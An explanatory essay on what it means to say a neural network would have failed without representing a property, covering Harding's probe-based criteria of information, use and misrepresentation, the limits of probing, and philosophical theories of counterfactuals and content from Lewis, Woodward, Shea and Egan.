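# Would a neural network have failed without representing a property? What the claim means and how it is tested

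## The claim and the setting

Researchers often explain what an artificial neural network does by saying what it represents. Suppose a network has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher may say that it succeeded by representing the subject of the sentence as singular. That explanation contains a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. It claims that the network would have failed if it had not represented the subject's grammatical number. Researchers explain failures in a similar way, by saying that a network represented some property of its input wrongly and would have succeeded if it had represented that property correctly.

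In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding tries to say what would make such claims true and how to test them. The paper begins with two invented examples.

The first concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained it to fill in missing words and to tell whether one sentence follows another in a document. Harding supposes that researchers train it further on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English, and that it then rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". The copy of the corpus on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, lists this sentence as acceptable, so a rejection would be an error. A researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This is plausible because "waltzes" is a verb in "she waltzes",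 and English does not allow two such verbs in a clause with nothing to join them. But other explanations fit the same error. BERT might have had the right part of speech for "waltzes" but handled "danced" wrongly, since "danced" seldom takes both an object and a phrase like "across the room", and in that case correcting the part of speech would not change the result.

The second example concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained only to predict how a text continues. Harding imagines giving GPT-3 the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", asking who was unwell, and getting the answer "the patient". With "he" in place of "she", the imagined answer is "the doctor". Neither answer is plainly wrong, because the sentence leaves open who was unwell. The hypothesis is that changing the pronoun alone changes the answer because GPT-3 represents the doctor as male.

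The published results on GPT-3 are less consistent than the example. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried 388 occupations in sentence openings such as "The detective was a" and found that for 83% of them GPT-3 gave a male word a higher probability than a female one. They also tested pronouns in sentences about people at work. Where the pronoun referred to the person with the occupation, the largest version of GPT-3 was the only one that was right more often for female pronouns (81.7%) than for male ones (76.7%). If it had simply represented most people with occupations as male, one would expect it to be right more often for male pronouns. Statistics about outputs can suggest a hypothesis about what a network represents, but here two sets of them suggest different hypotheses.

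Harding needs only that each explanation could be true or false, even if neither is correct, because someone then has to say what would make each one true.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a calculation on lists of numbers. For text, it first splits the input into words or pieces of words and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. In transformers such as BERT and GPT-3, layers also mix in numbers from other words in the text. The last layer produces the output. In the first example, the output is a probability for "grammatical" and one for "ungrammatical"; in GPT-3, it is a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the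 outputs score well on the training examples.

An activation vector is the list of numbers that one part of the network computes for one input. In the smaller of Google's two original versions of BERT, each layer computes 768 numbers for each word or piece of a word. The numbers are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what each one is about. They have had some success with networks that classify images. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the standard picture, in which early layers respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects.

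For an input s, any activation vector h(s) divides the network into two parts. The upstream system turns s into h(s), and the downstream system turns h(s) into the output. The researcher chooses where to divide the network. If h(s) is the vector for "waltzes" after BERT's sixth layer, the first six layers are upstream, and the other six layers and the final classifier are downstream. The explanation of the waltzes error is then that h(s) represents "waltzes" as a verb and the downstream system processes the sentence accordingly. Whether this is true may depend on the layer, since the sixth layer might not represent "waltzes" as a verb even if the ninth does.

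This is the simplest case, and real networks are more complicated. The vectors for "danced" and "across" also feed the later layers of BERT, so information about "waltzes" can reach the output without passing through the chosen vector.

Harding also ties each claim to a task, meaning a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Without that measure, "succeed" and "fail" would be undefined for a network. The task does not have to be the one the developers trained the network on. For example, OpenAI never trained GPT-3 specifically to resolve pronouns, but researchers can still ask how well it does so and why.

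### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" usually just means an activation vector, so whatever a layer computes is a representation of the input. Landau and Keren defend this as a productive term for engineers, but it is too loose for explaining behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that on this usage anything that lies causally between input and output counts, and quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's gibe that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If every activation vector is a representation, then a network with no representations has no activations. Such a network would have failed, but that is no evidence that it needed to represent any particular property.

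Philosophers of cognitive science use the word "representation" more strictly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and so to drive appropriate behaviour. It distinguishes the vehicle, which is the component itself, from the content, which is what the component stands for. In the first example, the vehicle is a list of 768 numbers and the content is a part of speech. The network computes with the vehicle, and people refer to the content to explain why those computations give good or bad outputs.

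In Harding's version of the stricter sense, the activation vectors must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible in principle for a vector to misrepresent the property. Yetman sets similar conditions on information and use but leaves out the third condition. Yetman also requires a representation to support behaviour across a range of tasks, whereas Harding requires only one. On both accounts, the property must make a difference to what the network does. Otherwise it makes no sense to say that the network would have failed without representing it.

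None of this implies that a network has thoughts or is aware of anything. The representations in question belong to components of the system, as a feature detector might belong to one stage of animal vision. This also doesn't guarantee that networks have representations in this sense. Harding finds it compelling that current networks do, but allows that the appearance may be misleading. In that case, one could describe a network's arithmetic and its input-output behaviour, but any further claim that it represents nouns or verbs would be false.

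### Reading a property off the activations

Researchers usually look for information about a property with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from activation vectors. In the procedure Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, the researcher runs many sentences through a trained network without changing its weights and records the activation vector at a chosen place each time. The researcher pairs each vector with the true value of the property, such as "noun" or "verb", then trains the probe on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest.

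Many probes are linear. For each possible value of the property, a linear probe multiplies every number in the vector by a learned weight and adds the products. It then converts the totals into probabilities. Training reduces a penalty, which for a single example is −log p, where p is the probability the probe assigned to the true value. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5. A probe that keeps the average penalty low on vectors not used in training has found a pattern linking the vectors to the property.

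Researchers have found many such patterns. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the peak of this work between 2016 and 2019. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists some of what probes have recovered since, including sentence structure, facts about the world, the truth of statements and, in one case, the correct answers to questions the network got wrong.

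In that last item, a probe could read the correct answer, but the network's output was still wrong. A probe's accuracy shows that the vectors contain information, but it doesn't show that the downstream system uses it. Even as evidence of information, accuracy needs a comparison. Belinkov asks what to make of a probe that scores 87.8, and points out that probes can read a good deal from the vectors of networks with random weights, and that a powerful probe may simply memorise its training examples. The deeper problem is how researchers train probes. They fit the probe to the vectors and the property labels without using the network's output, so the probe would be the same even if the downstream system ignored the property.

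Yetman uses a map of Toronto as an analogy. The map carries information about the city's streets, and also about the ink that was available at the factory where it was printed. An expert could learn about both from the map, but a driver uses only the information about the streets.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that networks do carry information of the second kind. The networks in the study had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One experiment used only the 69,652 training pairs in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help the network classify the pairs. A probe still read tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on an equal amount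 of data with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. In a related comparison on the full dataset, starting from random word vectors lowered the tense probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. So a probe may detect information left over from the components used to build a network, whether or not the task requires it.

A more direct check is to interfere with the network and observe its output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this with tiny networks trained on strings of nested brackets, where the task is to choose the right closing bracket. They could read from the network's internal states how many brackets were open, how far apart two brackets stood in the nesting, and which open bracket was due to close next. Deleting the directions in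 the activation vectors that encoded the first two properties had almost no effect. When they instead blocked the link that carries information from the bracket due to close, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. These are different kinds of damage, however, because blocking a link stops everything that passes along it. Their further tests also suggest that the deleted directions play some part in steering the link, so it is safer to call them unnecessary for the right answer than unused.

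The same gap appears in a much larger model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with nine billion weights. They instructed the model to give false answers to true-or-false questions. They then split its activation vectors into thousands of components and ranked these twice, once by how much weight the probe gave them and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top hundred of each ranking had only twelve components in common. Deleting components that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for components that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. We would expect the first group to have the largest effect, because it was chosen partly for the answer's sensitivity to it. But the small effect of the second group suggests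 that the answers depended little on most of what the probe relied on. This result needs some caution, because the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they ranked components on half of the statements and tested on the other half.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) concludes that finding out what information a network uses requires intervening on the network itself.

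### Two questions

An intervention can test either half of the claim, but the two halves require different inputs. One half is about whether the network uses what it represents. For example, the network succeeded on the sentence about the man and the children, and an intervention can test whether it would have failed if it had not represented the number of the subject. Inputs on which the network succeeded are best for this test, because an output that was already bad can't get much worse.

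The second question is whether the network would have succeeded on an input it failed, such as the sentence about the waltzes, if it had represented the property correctly. This question concerns misrepresentation, which Harding distinguishes from the lack of a representation. If BERT's activation vectors carried no information about parts of speech on any sentence, BERT would not represent parts of speech at all, and so could not misrepresent one. Misrepresentation requires that the vectors carry such information in general, and that the downstream system treats "waltzes" as the wrong part of speech in this sentence. A yes to the first question does not settle the second, because BERT could rely on parts of speech in all its successes and still reject this sentence for an unrelated reason.

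To answer the first question, researchers delete the property from activation vectors, replace its value with a different one, or train networks that never learn it. To answer the second, they take inputs on which a network failed, insert the property's true value, and check whether the output improves.

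## Why such a claim might explain success or failure

An experiment can show that a network does worse after someone changes its activation vectors. Treating that result as an explanation of the network's original success requires a view about what makes a counterfactual claim true. It also requires a reason to say that a vector represents something, when its numbers already determine what the later layers do with it.

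### What "had it not" means

The best-known theory of such claims is the philosopher David Lewis's. *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) builds an analysis on David Hume's 1748 remark that, with a cause and its effect, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis ranks possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been, by their overall similarity to the actual world. "If A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. When two distinct events have both happened, the second depends causally on the first if it would not have happened without the first.

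To apply Lewis's analysis to the network that correctly preferred "waves" in "The man with the children ___ at us", we have to find the closest world in which its vectors do not represent the subject as singular. Lewis gives great weight to large regions of exact match with the actual world, and allows "a small miracle" to extend them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, this normally means holding the past fixed until just before the supposed change. We may not "backtrack" by reasoning that a different vector would have required a different sentence or different training. So the closest world contains the same trained network reading the same sentence. The early layers run as they did, something alters the vector, and the later layers use the altered vector. A researcher who edits a vector mid-computation does something very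 like Lewis's small miracle. A network that never learned about grammatical number is a more distant possibility, and it bears on a different question.

This still leaves open how the vector should change. It could carry no information about number, it could represent the subject as plural, or it could become gibberish, in which case the network would probably fail regardless of what it had been relying on. Lewis accepts that similarity between worlds is vague and that causal claims are vague as a result, but an experimenter has to pick one change.

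James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a theory closer to laboratory practice. Woodward argues that explaining an outcome means giving information that answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and that interventions determine the answers. An intervention sets one variable from outside, overrides its usual causes, and affects the outcome only through that variable. For example, a barometer reading falls before a storm, but moving the needle by hand neither causes nor prevents the storm, so the reading is not a cause of it. Changing "man" to "men" in the sentence is not an intervention on what one vector represents, because it also changes everything else the network computes from that word. Editing the vector could be such an intervention, provided the edit changed nothing else that matters to the output.

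By this standard, "it would have failed without representing number" explains rather little, because it answers only one such question. If the vector carried no information about number, Harding would predict that BERT gives "waves" and "wave" roughly equal probability. If the vector represented the subject as plural, we would expect BERT to prefer "wave". The network does badly in both cases, but only the preference for "wave" would show that its output depends on the value it represents. Lewis makes a similar point about measurement when he says that a working barometer has a range of possible readings that depend on a range of possible pressures.

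Lewis also requires the cause and the effect to be distinct. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" does not cause you to write "Larry", because it is part of writing it. Claims about representation can have the same problem. If "representing number" partly means carrying information whose loss would make the network do worse, then any network that represents number would do worse without it by definition. To avoid this, researchers have to identify the information in the vector without looking at performance, so that it remains possible for the test to find no drop in performance.

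Causation does not always require dependence. Lewis counts one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before, even if something else would have brought about the effect without the first event. So a network that would have succeeded without representing a property may still have succeeded because it represented that property.

### A system that can get things wrong

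Nothing so far is specific to representation. A blown fuse has effects and supports counterfactuals, but it cannot be mistaken about anything. Correlation alone does not make a mistake possible. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about research into how networks work internally, describes an internal state that responds to horses and also to cows seen at night. If the state represents whatever it correlates with, it represents "horse, or cow at night" and is right in both cases. Landau and Keren call this Fodor's disjunction problem, after the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and say that any theory of representation must deal with it.

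Many philosophers deal with it by appealing to functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it stops, so there is a standard it can fail to meet. Harding motivates the conditions on representation with a version of this approach that the philosopher Nicholas Shea calls varitel semantics in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018).

Shea's account begins with a system's "task functions", which are outputs that meet two conditions. First, the output must be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. Second, a history must explain why the system produces it: natural selection favoured the output, the system learned it from feedback, or it helped an organism survive. A child who claps because clapping has made a parent smile has acquired a task function by learning. Deliberate design can replace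 this history, but Shea sets design aside when explaining where content ultimately comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content.

Shea's account also relies on correlation. A state F carries information about a condition G if P(G | F) ≠ P(G), that is, if learning that F obtains changes the probability of G. Such correlations are everywhere, so Shea considers only those that hold throughout some region for a single underlying reason, which a system can rely on in new cases. Someone who has learned from young trees that rings match years will be right about a tree with forty-two rings, even if they have never seen one so old. Of the correlations a system can exploit, only those that directly explain how it performs its task functions fix content. The system must also process the states that carry these correlations in steps that amount to an algorithm for the task.

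Shea illustrates this with a small machine that moves along a line and recharges at a power source. One internal quantity, r, varies with the machine's position, and another, t, holds a target value. The machine computes the difference δ = t − r and uses it to set the speed of its wheels. At first t changes at random, so the machine keeps heading for different places. When it happens to reach the power source and recharge, t stays at its current value. From then on the machine returns to that spot from wherever it starts, so reaching the power source has become a task function through learning.

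Suppose the power source is at 8 metres and t has settled at 8. A machine at 3 metres has r = 3 and δ = 5, so it drives forward. As it moves, r rises and δ shrinks until, at 8 metres, δ is zero and the machine stops. Now suppose noise makes r 2 too high. The machine stops when r reaches 8, but it is then at 6 metres, two metres short. Shea would explain the failure by saying that r misrepresented the machine's position. The counterfactual follows, because if r had been correct and everything else the same, the machine would have reached the power source.

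In both runs the machine performs the same subtraction and responds to the result in the same way. This procedure leads to the power source only when r and t match the conditions they matched while the machine was acquiring its task function, so correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. The explanation also depends on the machine's history. Shea imagines an identical machine that an earthquake has assembled by chance in an engineer's workshop. If a random event changed its target from one place to another before it had ever recharged, there would be no fact about whether it had gone wrong or simply acquired a new destination.

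The quantity r might also correlate with other things, such as the brightness of a light shining along the line. Shea suggests a fallible test for choosing between the candidates, which is to find the correlation that would most improve performance if strengthened and most harm it if weakened. A stronger correlation with position would help the machine more than a stronger correlation with brightness, so position is the better candidate.

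Training can play the same role for a neural network as the lucky recharge does for the machine. One change to the weights might make a vector vary a little more with the subject's number, and another might make the later layers respond to that variation. If the outputs then score better, training pushes the weights further in the same direction. Shea notes that the correlation and the behaviour can develop together in this way in artificial networks. The later layers then treat the vector as they do partly because it carried information about number.

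### Does the content do any work?

One could still explain everything the machine does without mentioning position or power sources, by describing how a voltage in one component changes a voltage in another and makes the wheels turn. A network can be explained the same way, because its weights and input determine every number it computes. This raises the question of why an explanation should mention content at all.

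Shea argues that describing a system by what its states represent captures patterns that a step-by-step description misses. When a finger pulls a rifle's trigger, the firing pin moves and the bullet leaves the barrel. Saying that the pin represents the finger's movement would only relabel a step in this process. Representation becomes useful when many different inputs lead to the same internal state because they share a more distant condition, and that state then guides behaviour suited to the condition. A network would fit this description if it handled "the man", "my sister" and "the dog that chased the cats" alike because each is a singular subject. The benefit varies. Shea thinks that a thermostat with two ways of sensing warmth may have representations, but that mentioning them adds little to an explanation of how it works.

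None of this shows that content causes anything. Shea draws on Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's distinction between properties that cause an effect and properties that are relevant to explaining it. A peg's squareness explains why it won't go into a round hole, though one could argue that the cause is the wood at the points of contact. Shea claims only that content is relevant in this sense and stays neutral on whether it is a cause. Shea also points out that if we reject content as the "real" cause in favor of the voltages that carry it, the same reasoning would lead us to reject the voltages in favor of particles.

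Woodward's theory allows a stronger defence. Many different lists of 768 numbers could represent a subject as singular. Suppose that swapping one of these lists for another leaves "waves" as the preferred verb, while swapping it for one that represents a plural subject changes the verb. Then a change to the list matters to the verb only if it changes whether the subject is represented as singular or plural. Michael Rescorla's *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2014) uses an interventionist theory to argue that content can be causally relevant to what a computer does. It rejects the common picture of computation as the manipulation of symbols by their form alone.

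In a related argument, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) claim in *Structural representations: causally relevant and different from detectors* that when a representation resembles what it represents, as a map resembles a city, the resemblance itself affects whether the user succeeds. A version of the argument works for Shea's machine. If the power source is moved from 8 metres to 6 and the machine is left unchanged, its internal quantities and movements stay the same, but it stops in the wrong place. Its internal states alone therefore cannot explain its success, which also depends on whether they match the world.

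A sceptic can reply that the match had no effect on the movements, and that success is defined by how the movements fit the world. I think the sceptic is right about the movements, but the match does matter to the claims at issue, which are about success and failure.

The philosopher Frances Egan accepts most of this but denies that content is needed. In *Content is pragmatic* (Egan 2020), she objects to the step where Shea picks one correlation out of many. The visual state that triggers a frog's tongue correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects. Shea prefers the last because it connects most directly with the frog's getting food. Egan replies that all three correlations are equally real, that the frog exploits all of them, and that the preference for the most direct explanation belongs to the theorist. On her view, saying that the state represents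 food is convenient shorthand for facts about internal structures and what they correlate with, and those facts provide the explanation.

An earlier paper, Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, separates a mechanism's mathematical description from the "gloss" that relates it to a task. Egan imagines a visual mechanism whose states track the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism track shadows. Both compute the same mathematical function. A textbook for both planets could say that the states represent "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows, but readers on Earth would find it less helpful than one about edges. Egan concludes that the choice of content depends on what an audience wants explained. For Shea, a system's surroundings help determine its content, so the two mechanisms could represent different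 things whatever the audience.

This disagreement matters less for experiments on networks than it may seem. Egan is a realist about the internal structures, so she can accept that changing one of them would have made the network fail. Her objection applies to the label, meaning the property that the structure is said to represent. In most English sentences, for example, the subject is also the first noun, so a state that tracks the number of one also tracks the number of the other. Researchers can separate the two with sentences such as "Near the children, the man waves", whereas a similar test is harder to arrange for a frog in a pond. Such sentences narrow the choice of label, but some properties will coincide in every sentence anyone has tried. Calder and Lee, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a review of Shea's book, also remain "somewhat unconvinced" that the theory secures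 a robust realism about representation. They would like more argument for the step from saying that content is useful in explanations to saying that it is real.

A more radical possibility is that networks represent nothing in the stricter sense. Harding calls this view an error theory about representational explanations. There would then be no algorithm, in the vision scientist David Marr's sense, between a network's input-output behaviour and its arithmetic. The network might choose "waves" by adding up thousands of small effects of particular word combinations, none of which corresponds to whether the subject is singular or plural.

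If so, the claim that the network would have failed without representing number is false on Lewis's analysis, because the network already lacks the representation in the actual world and succeeded anyway. Unlike Egan's view, the error theory could conflict with experimental results. It would be hard to maintain for a network in which changing one identifiable piece of information reliably changed the verb and little else.

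### Who sets the standard of failure?

The obvious source of a standard for a trained network is its training. Landau and Keren see Shea's notion of function, which relies less on evolution, as a way to apply this kind of theory to language models, which did not evolve. In one respect, the standard is easier to identify for networks than for animals, because developers write down the training objective. But Harding points out several complications. Developers often train a model in stages with different objectives. It is unclear whether a model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt has acquired a function by learning. Developers also abandon less successful models, which is a further kind of selection.

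In the waltzes example, rejecting the sentence is a failure by either standard, because the imagined researchers trained BERT on the corpus labels and also want it to judge acceptability. The standards can give different results when a model has learned only to predict text. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp*, a speaker considers a language model that writes that the earth is flat. The speaker says we can call this false, but only in the way we might call a Wikipedia article false. Judged as a predictor of the next words, the model is doing well and has misrepresented nothing.

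The objection works for falsehoods that the training text makes likely, but a text predictor can still misrepresent other things. A model that mistook "waltzes" for a verb halfway through a sentence would tend to predict the wrong next words, which is a mistake even by the standard of prediction. One commenter on the dialogue thinks that all errors are of this kind, and that responding to a cow with a "horse" state is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. The speakers explore the answer that what a state represents depends on what training optimised it to do. If so, researchers have to study the training as well as the finished network to find out what a state represents.

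Neither proposal covers every task users set. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions falsely, so a false answer followed their instructions, but someone measuring truthfulness would count it as a failure.

Harding lets the researcher specify the task and makes representation relative to that choice. This avoids the dispute over whether a language model's states mean anything independently of human interpretation. Harding adds that misrepresentation will usually, but not always, make the output worse. A fault in the upstream system may cause misrepresentation, as may a change in the inputs since training, though some philosophers would not count the second case as misrepresentation.

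Shea's histories explain both how a system succeeds and why it has states suited to succeeding. If a researcher instead stipulates a task that played no part in training, only the first explanation is available. Harding's approach would also allow a network with weights assembled by chance to represent things, as long as it performed the stipulated task in the right way, whereas on Shea's view such a network would at first have no task functions. If misrepresentation depends on a task that someone has chosen, Harding's view is close to Egan's, on which a mechanism misrepresents only relative to the capacity a theorist wants to explain.

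The philosopher Robert Rupert questions whether success and failure should be so central. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary that shares its main title with Shea's book, Rupert (2021) argues that cognitive science explains patterns of behaviour, whether or not anyone regards them as successes. For example, people who have just seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to say "lamp" when asked to name furniture. Psychologists explain this effect with representations, even though it is neither a success nor a failure.

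Harding's example of the doctor and the patient is similar, since neither of GPT-3's hypothetical answers is wrong. A researcher could test whether the answer depends on GPT-3 representing the doctor as male by changing the represented gender and seeing whether the answer changes. But the sentence does not give the doctor's gender, so the researcher has no correct gender to substitute and no basis for saying that GPT-3 misrepresented it.

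## Defining the test: what counts as not representing the property

To test whether a network would have failed without representing a property, a researcher has to stop it from representing that property without changing anything else. This requires a definition of representation that can be checked by experiment. Harding uses the criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation, but treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions, because philosophers will want to develop them in different ways.

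The criteria are easiest to see in a system whose workings are fully known. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that takes two shapes and two faces as input and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Its variable B1 is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they differ, and B2 does the same for the facial expressions. The circuit outputs 1, meaning "yes", if B1 and B2 are equal, and 0 otherwise. B2 carries information about whether the faces match, and the circuit uses this information to get the right output. B2 can also be wrong. If the shapes match and both faces smile, B1 and B2 are both 1 and the circuit outputs 1. If someone then forces B2 to 0, the circuit outputs 0, which would be right only if the faces differed.

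A trained network has no such labelled variables, so Harding defines each criterion through the predictions of probes.

### Information

Suppose that half the sentences in a task have singular subjects and half have plural ones. Before seeing an activation vector, we are as uncertain as possible about the number of the subject. Entropy measures this uncertainty. If a property Z takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy H(Z) is the sum of −p log₂ p over those values, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when one value is certain. H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the vector h. The difference is the mutual information between the property and the vectors:

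I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Nobody can calculate H(Z | h) directly, because it depends on the true probability of each value given each vector, but a probe can give an upper bound. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that a probe's expected penalty equals H(Z | h) plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty can never be lower than H(Z | h). The information the vectors carry about Z is therefore at least H(Z) minus the expected penalty.

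For example, if the average penalty were 0.3 bits, the vectors would carry at least 0.7 bits of information about number in these sentences. If nine in ten subjects were singular, H(Z) would be only 0.47 bits, and the same penalty would mean at least 0.17 bits of information. Harding therefore says that the vectors bear information about a property if someone can find a successful probe, meaning one whose average penalty on new inputs is below some threshold.

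The criterion that a network's vectors contain information about a property is easy to meet. Pimentel and colleagues point out that BERT's vectors cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the original sentence, since a calculation can lose information about its input but cannot add any. If every word in every sentence gets a different vector, which is a mild assumption, BERT loses no information. They tested eleven languages, and in only five did BERT's vectors yield more information about parts of speech than vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates a related problem with an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with an opponent's plans even if nobody who intercepts it can decrypt it. Information in a network's vectors helps explain the network only if its later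 layers can extract it.

### Deleting the information and nothing else

Harding defines use counterfactually. A system uses the information a vector carries about a property if the system's output would get worse if that information, relative to how the downstream system decodes it, were reduced and the vector were otherwise unchanged.

Mutual information is a fact about many vectors, so it cannot tell us how much information a single vector bears. Harding looks instead at how uncertain a probe is when given that vector. The lower the entropy of the probe's prediction, the more information the vector bears relative to that probe, whether or not the prediction is correct. An edit a, which turns the vector h(s) into a(h(s)), satisfies the *ablate condition* if it raises this entropy for every successful probe g that could plausibly stand in for the downstream system:

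H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

The *control condition* protects the other properties. For each of them, and for every plausible and successful probe g for that property, the prediction must barely move:

D_KL(g(h(s)) ‖ g(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

Harding calls an edit that satisfies both conditions an ablate intervention. It is an ideal version of a removal intervention, which is an edit meant to delete one property from an activation vector.

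The vector (x₁, x₂) = (1, 1) illustrates the conditions. Suppose a probe calculates the probability that the subject is singular as σ(2x₁), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The result is 0.88, with an entropy of 0.53 bits. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the probability to 0.50 and raises the entropy to 1 bit, so the edit satisfies the ablate condition for this probe.

Suppose we also want the edit to leave two other properties alone. A probe for tense reads only the second number, as σ(2x₂), and gives 0.88 both before and after the edit. A probe for whether the sentence is a question reads the sum, as σ(x₁ + x₂). Its prediction falls from 0.88 to 0.73, a KL divergence of about 0.1 bits, so the control condition fails. If the network then does worse, we can't tell whether it needed the information about number or about questions. Harding gives a similar case in which an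 edit aimed at number also scrambles the information about a sentence's grammatical structure. BERT might then give "waves" and "wave" equal probability, as predicted, but because of the scrambled structural information rather than the loss of information about number.

Other edits to x₁ give different results:

| New value of x₁ | Number probe: probability of "singular" | Entropy of that prediction (bits) | Question probe |
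|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Changing x₁ to 0.9 satisfies the ablate condition and barely changes the question probe's output. Harding notes that the ablate condition is easy to satisfy, which may make the control condition easier to satisfy than it appears. But a network that relied heavily on number might give almost the same output after losing so little information about number.

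The condition also permits edits that go too far. Changing x₁ to −0.5 raises the entropy from 0.53 to 0.84 bits, but the probe now favours "plural". If the network chose the wrong verb after this edit, the cause could be false information about number rather than missing information. Iterative null space projection (INLP), a widely used removal method, avoids this problem for the probes it trains by making them completely uncertain. But complete uncertainty is the right target only when the property's values are equally common. If nine in ten subjects were singular, a good probe should give "singular" a probability of 0.9 for a vector with no information about number. That prediction has lower entropy than one of 0.88, so Harding's measure would count the change from 0.88 to 0.9 as adding information.

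### Getting worse in an expected way

Under Harding's working definition, a system uses the information about a property on an input if and only if an ablate intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way". An example from a reviewer of the paper shows why the last phrase is needed. A network continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit changes this to 50% each, the network has lost its ability to choose between singular and plural verbs, as we would expect if it had been using the subject's grammatical number. If the edit instead leads to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may be worse for the task, but the network still distinguishes singular from plural. The philosopher Rosa Cao, whom Yetman quotes, likewise expects behaviour to change in "intelligible ways relating to the putative content" of a representation.

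The expected effect also depends on the input. "The man waved" and "the men waved" have the same verb, so a network can supply "waved" without representing the subject's number. If an edit aimed at number makes the network do worse on such sentences, the edit has probably damaged something else. Harding recommends using inputs like these to check whether an edit satisfies the control condition.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that a stroke could disrupt a frog's response to prey, and so could stimulating exactly the right neurons to make it snap at a worm that isn't there. Both would change the frog's behaviour, but only the second would do so through what the neurons represent.

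Damaging a system can give misleading evidence about what its parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of a processor from early home computers and games consoles, which has 3,510 transistors. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that such a transistor is dedicated to that game.

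The processor would have failed to run Donkey Kong without that transistor, but Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and have no special connection with any game. On Harding's criteria, a researcher would have to name a property that the transistor bears information about and then show that the failure matches the loss of that property. The game's failure to start can't show this, because it would match the loss of almost any property. Jonas and Kording think the experiment could have been more meaningful if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Removing a transistor might then have produced a recognisable kind of wrong answer.

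### Installing a different value

The entropy of a prediction does not depend on whether the prediction is right. For example, if a sentence with a singular subject produces the vector (−1, 1), the number probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.88, and the entropy is 0.53 bits, the same as for the correct prediction. Mutual information has the same limitation. Baker and colleagues describe someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's visual states depend on the scene as closely as before, so they carry just as much information about it.

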